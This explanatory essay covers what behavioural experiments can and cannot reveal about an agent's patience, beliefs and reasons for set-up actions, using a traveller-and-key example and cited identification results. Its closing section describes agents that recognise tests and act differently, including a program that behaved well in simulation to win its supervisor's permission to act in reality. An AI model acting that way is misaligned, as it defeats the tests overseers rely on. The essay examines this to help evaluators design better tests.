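To learn the discount factor from choices, economists look for two situations with the same immediate pay-off but different prospects. They call the assumption of equal immediate pay-offs an "exclusion restriction". Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare drug plans with a gap in coverage. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost up to $5,726. Two patients in the 25% range pay the same share today, but the one closer to the gap has more reason to buy fewer drugs now. Chevalier and Goolsbee's study of textbooks relied on the same idea, because a new edition changes a book's resale price but not its usefulness during the course.

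Abbring and Daljord show that a larger response does not always mean a more patient person, and that several discount factors may fit the same response.

Suppose that the door is one junction after the fork, and that each junction multiplies the weight of a minute by δ. A new sign announces that the shortcut will save 5 extra minutes at the door but cost 5 extra minutes one junction later. The errand itself stays the same. The value of fetching the key rises by

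5δ − 5δ² = 5δ(1 − δ)

If key-fetching rises from 92.4% to 94.8%, the same formula implies that the key has become worth 0.8 minutes more. Then δ(1 − δ) = 0.16, so δ is either 0.2 or 0.8. An impatient traveller (δ = 0.2) responds weakly because the extra saving hardly counts, and a patient one (δ = 0.8) does so because the delay that follows cancels out most of the saving.

Given how often the traveller fetches the key on ordinary trips, the link score is 0.08 if the traveller is impatient (δ = 0.2) and 0.59 if the traveller is patient (δ = 0.8). The experimenter could distinguish the two cases by announcing the extra saving without the later delay, which would be worth 1 minute to the impatient traveller and 4 minutes to the patient one.

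A response of zero would be just as ambiguous, because 5δ(1 − δ) is zero both for a traveller who ignores the future (δ = 0) and for one who gives it full weight (δ = 1). But the expression never exceeds 1.25, so a response equivalent to 2 minutes would show that some part of the model was wrong, such as the assumption that the errand had stayed the same.

Abbring and Daljord work out a similar case, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options in three possible situations. One option brings the same immediate pay-off in two of the situations, and the person chooses it 50% of the time in one and 49% in the other. Given how each choice affects the situations that follow, this difference fits a discount factor of either 0.34 or 0.95. As the discount factor rises from 0, the predicted difference in the log odds grows to about 0.07 and then shrinks, so it equals the observed value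 of 0.04 at two points.

They prove that one exclusion restriction usually leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, apart from values very close to 1. Only one is possible if the effects of today's choice can't last beyond the next step. For example, a bus manager who replaces an engine resets its mileage to zero, so the old mileage no longer affects later outcomes. In the example with the sign, the effects last two steps, so up to two discount factors can fit.

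These results depend on knowing the form of the randomness in people's choices, such as the formula for the noisy traveller. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if researchers assume almost nothing about this randomness, they can no longer rule out any discount factor from 0 to 1.

### Impatience about now or about the future

A single discount factor may also be too simple. Many people give extra weight to the present but weigh different future dates more evenly. Economists describe this "present bias" by multiplying every future benefit once by β, and by δ for each period of delay. A benefit one period away has weight βδ, and a benefit two periods away has weight βδ².

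*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extends the earlier results to people who know about their own bias. Again, every pair of values for β and δ fits the choices if the pay-offs are unrestricted. With two exclusion restrictions and at least three periods, usually only a finite number of pairs fit. But in practice, the data give a precise estimate of the product βδ and poor estimates of β and δ separately.

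A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 gives a benefit in the next period a weight of 0.63, and a person with β = 0.66 and δ = 0.95 gives it a weight of 0.627. For a benefit two periods away, the weights are 0.567 and 0.596, only 0.029 apart. An experimenter would need a very large sample to detect the resulting difference in how often these two people take a set-up action.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for changes of mind instead. In a classic example, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Someone who expects to change their mind may also want to restrict their own options, for instance by locking savings away. This is an announced removal that people choose for themselves, and wanting one is a more direct sign of present bias than how strongly they respond to a removal imposed by someone else.

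### Why removing one door is not enough

Actually removing the pay-off action avoids most of these assumptions, because the experimenter sees what the agent does without it. But even removing each action on its own can fail to distinguish two very different agents.

Suppose the key opens two doors, A and B. Using either saves 8 minutes, but a traveller can use only one per trip. Coins lie beside the key. The hurried traveller doesn't care about them, but a coin-hunter values them at 8 minutes and also likes to get home quickly. Both travellers use door A when it works and door B otherwise. The table shows the length of each traveller's trip with and without fetching the key, minus 8 minutes when the coin-hunter collects the coins.

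| | Hurried traveller, with key / without | Coin-hunter, with key / without |
|---|---|---|
| Both doors work | 15 / 20: fetches | 7 / 20: fetches |
| A blocked, with notice | 15 / 20: fetches | 7 / 20: fetches |
| B blocked, with notice | 15 / 20: fetches | 7 / 20: fetches |
| Both blocked, with notice | 23 / 20: leaves | 15 / 20: fetches |
| A unlocked, with notice | 15 / 12: leaves | 7 / 12: fetches |

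In the first three rows, the two travellers make the same choice about the key and then use the same door. For both, every link score from the key to a single door is 0. Ordinary trips and single removals therefore can't distinguish the two travellers, however many trips we record. Yet the hurried traveller fetches the key only because of the doors, while the coin-hunter would fetch it without them. So single removals don't identify whether a set-up action depends on what comes later. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that if an agent does A to enable either B or C, constraining only B or only C would not reveal the full relationship.

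Removing pairs of actions doesn't always solve the problem, since a key might open three equally good doors, and removing two leaves the third. With m later actions, an experimenter could remove any of 2^m − 1 sets. Ten later actions give 1,023 sets, and twenty give more than a million.

### Finding the back-up

The experimenter can also measure one door's link while the other door stays out of use:

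score for A with B blocked = P(fetches key | B blocked) − P(fetches key | both blocked)

The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for the hurried traveller and 1 − 1 = 0 for the coin-hunter. Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure does the same when it holds all the other rules fixed. For example, a companion could follow an instruction never to use door B while the experimenter changes the instruction for door A.

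The last row of the table shows another solution, the guarantee test. If door A is unlocked, the hurried traveller no longer needs a key because one open door is enough, but the coin-hunter still wants the coins.

Unlocking one door works here because the doors are alternatives. If they stood one after the other on the same route and each saved 8 minutes, the traveller could use both. Whether A was blocked or unlocked, the key would save 8 minutes at B for a 3-minute detour. The hurried traveller would therefore fetch the key in both tests, just like the coin-hunter. The experimenter would again have to block both doors or unlock both.

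If removing more options never makes the key more attractive, the experimenter can search more quickly than by trying every set. The experimenter first removes all the later actions at once. If the traveller still fetches the key, the search is over, because none of those actions is necessary for the choice, separately or together. If the traveller leaves the key, the experimenter restores the actions one at a time, removing an action again only if the traveller fetches the key once it is restored.

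With two doors, a fountain and a bakery, this procedure ends with the fountain and bakery open and both doors blocked. For m later actions, it takes at most m + 1 groups of removal trips, or 11 for ten actions. But it finds only one set whose removal matters, and there may be others. The condition also fails if a later option competes with the doors. For instance, removing a free bus home could make the key more useful.

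### Four explanations for a weak response

Suppose a traveller fetches the key on 60% of ordinary trips and on 40% of trips with the sign. The score is 0.2, with no back-up door to explain why it is so low. At least four kinds of traveller would produce these figures:

- A traveller who discounts heavily gives the 8 minutes at the door only 20% of their weight.
- A traveller who doubts the sign thinks there is still an 80% chance that the door works.
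- A traveller with little at stake saves only 1.6 minutes at the door.
- A noisy traveller cares about all 8 minutes but has a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

The sign has the same weak effect on each of these travellers. It lowers the log odds by 0.8, since 0.5 × 8 × 0.2, 0.5 × 1.6 and 0.1 × 8 all equal 0.8. To produce the figures, the travellers must also dislike the errand by different amounts. It is as unpleasant as 0.8 minutes of walking for the travellers with heavy discounting or little at stake, 7.2 minutes for the doubter and 4 minutes for the noisy one. An observer who doesn't know how much the traveller minds the errand can't use these differences to tell them apart.

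Further experiments can distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter could move the door right beside the key, so there is no delay to discount, or show the traveller the blocked door before the trip, so the traveller is certain that it is blocked. The experimenter could also put coins worth 4 minutes beside the key, but this assumes knowing what the coins are worth to the traveller.

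| | Door beside the key, no sign | Proof that the door is blocked | Coins added, no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy discounting | 97% | 40% | 92% |
| Doubt about the sign | 60% | 3% | 92% |
| Little at stake | 60% | 40% | 92% |
| Noisy choices | 60% | 40% | 69% |

The percentages show how often each traveller fetches the key. Moving the door affects only the traveller who discounts, and proof affects only the one who doubts. The coins have much less effect on the noisy traveller than on the others. If all three tests count against these explanations, the traveller probably has little to gain at the door. Several of these causes may act on a real person at once, and then the experimenter needs to measure the size of each effect.

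A vague announcement makes behaviour even harder to predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that past behaviour rules out none of an AI system's possible choices when the system knows something in its environment has changed but the observer doesn't know what the system believes the change is. A sign that read only "changes ahead" would leave an experimenter in the same position, since one traveller might expect a blocked door and another a better shortcut.

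### What many interventions reveal

Results from one experiment don't automatically carry over to another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments after learning the effect of each. In a new setting, patients also take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two internal models that agree with everything observed, but the AI would choose the first treatment for these patients under one model and the second under the other. Watching the AI in more settings, including ones where someone has changed other variables, narrows down the possible models.

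With enough interventions, the range can shrink to one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study an agent that always makes the best choice after learning of any change to its environment. They prove that an observer who knows the agent's goal and its choice after every such change can almost always reconstruct the environment's causal model, meaning which variables affect which others and how strongly. The reconstruction covers everything that influences how well the agent does, even variables the agent can't see when it chooses.

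The proof works by finding the points where the agent switches from one choice to another. If the experimenter varies the announced chance that the door works, a traveller who makes no mistakes switches at three in eight. An observer who knows that the detour takes 3 minutes can conclude that the traveller expects the door to save 3 ÷ (3/8) = 8 minutes if it works.

An imperfect agent switches less predictably. Suppose the traveller sometimes makes a choice that is, on average, up to 0.4 minutes worse than the best one. They might then switch at any odds between 32.5% and 42.5%, and the observer can conclude only that the expected saving is between about 7.1 and 9.2 minutes. If the traveller's choices can be 0.8 minutes worse, the range roughly doubles in width, to between 6.3 and 10.9 minutes.

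Richens and Everitt prove that this holds generally. The error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the agent's losses while those losses are small, and the weakest causal connections disappear from the model first. They find the same pattern in 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables.

Richens and Everitt's theorems don't cover actions that set up later ones. They apply to a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, whereas a set-up action matters because of what it changes. Richens and Everitt expect that the results can be extended, since assuming the decision has no effect on the environment mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorems also assume that the agent can handle a very large set of changes and that the observer knows the agent's goal exactly.

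Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover sequences of actions. Instead of changing the environment, the observer gives the agent different goals. Each goal offers two alternatives that can't both happen, and the agent's choice shows which it is more likely to achieve. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, n the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and f the highest rate at which it fails compared with a perfect agent. The error in the observer's estimate of P is then at most

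√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − f)))

For a result that happens half the time, a perfect agent that can handle 51-step goals reveals the result's probability, P, to within 0.1. If it can handle 201-step goals, the error is at most 0.05. An agent that handles 51-step goals but succeeds only half as often as a perfect one reveals P to within 0.14. An agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about P, even if it pursues them perfectly.

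These guarantees apply to agents that meet the same standard on every goal, which real agents rarely do. Richens and colleagues also trained agents that failed completely at some goals, and the researchers could still recover fairly accurate models from them as long as the agents did well on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) accounts for uneven ability by certifying the model one transition at a time, where a transition is a particular result of a particular action in a particular state.

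Even a perfect description of the agent's model of the world wouldn't show why it fetched the key, because an agent that collects keys and an agent in a hurry to get through the door can both know that the key opens the door. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy contains a model of the world, but they note that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Would the traveller have left the key last Tuesday?

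An experiment measures how often the traveller fetches the key with and without the sign, but we can't observe the same trip both ways. If the traveller fetched the key last Tuesday, when there was no sign, we can't observe whether a sign would have stopped them.

For the noisy traveller, the sign would change the choice from fetching the key to leaving it on at least 0.924 − 0.182 = 74.2% of all trips. The share could be as high as 81.8% if, on every trip where they would leave the key when there is a sign, they would fetch it without one. The chance that a sign would have stopped them on Tuesday is therefore between 80% and 88%, and more trips wouldn't narrow this range.

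For a traveller who fetches the key 60% of the time without the sign and 40% with it, the chance could be anything from a third to 100%, a much wider range.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that behaviour alone can never show whether an AI system regards its own decision as fair. A decision is fair in this sense if a person would have done equally well as a member of a different group.

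### Agents that notice the test

All these experiments assume that the agent treats a test like any other trip. An announced removal has to inform the agent that the door is blocked but should not reveal that somebody is studying the response.

Suppose the hurried traveller wants to keep the shortcut secret, so they still fetch the key whenever they realise that a closure is a test. If they recognise every test, the score is 0 and the data are identical to those of someone who would always fetch the key. If the noisy traveller recognised half of the tests and fetched the key as often as usual on those trips, the estimate would fall from 0.742 to 0.371. A helpful traveller might instead leave the key because the experimenter seems to expect it, which would create the appearance of a link where none exists.

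If an agent can recognise every test, no amount of testing can show whether it behaves the same way elsewhere, because an agent that does and one that doesn't could produce the same test results. The program that did its job in the simulation so that its supervisor would let it act in reality was an example of an agent that behaves differently outside tests.

With a real closure, pretending at least slows the hurried traveller down, because fetching a useless key takes 3 minutes each time. Suppose they would give up as much as 10 minutes to keep the secret in a test, and can't tell tests from genuine closures. If a share p of closures are tests, pretending at every closure gains them an average of 10p − 3 minutes per closure, so it is worthwhile only if more than 30% of closures are tests. An experimenter who runs two tests for every eight genuine closures would therefore see the traveller's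 real response, provided that the tests look like genuine closures and the experimenter has a reasonable idea of how much the traveller values the secret.

### What each kind of data identifies

The table assumes that the experimenter has unlimited data of each kind and that the agent doesn't recognise the tests, except in the last row.

| Data | What they identify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
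| Ordinary behaviour | The policy in situations that occur | Whether the agent would act differently without the pay-off action |
| Ordinary behaviour, with an assumed planner, discount factor and form of noise | Link scores, if choices vary enough | Whether the assumptions are right |
| Choices in two situations with the same immediate pay-off but different futures, with an assumed form of noise | Usually a finite set of discount factors | Which one is right, if there are several |
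| Announced removal of one later action | The link score for that action | Back-up options, and why a response is weak |
| Guarantee of one result | Whether the agent still takes the set-up action when it has that result for free | Other results that would be sufficient reasons |
| Announced removal of every set of later actions | Which sets the set-up action depends on | What the agent wants from those actions, and why a response is weak |
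| A near-perfect agent's choices after every change to its environment, with a known goal | An approximate causal model of the environment, for decisions that don't affect it | How the agent arrives at its choices |
| Trips with and without a removal, for one past occasion | A range for the chance that the agent would have acted differently | The exact chance |
| Tests that the agent recognises | Behaviour in tests | Behaviour elsewhere |
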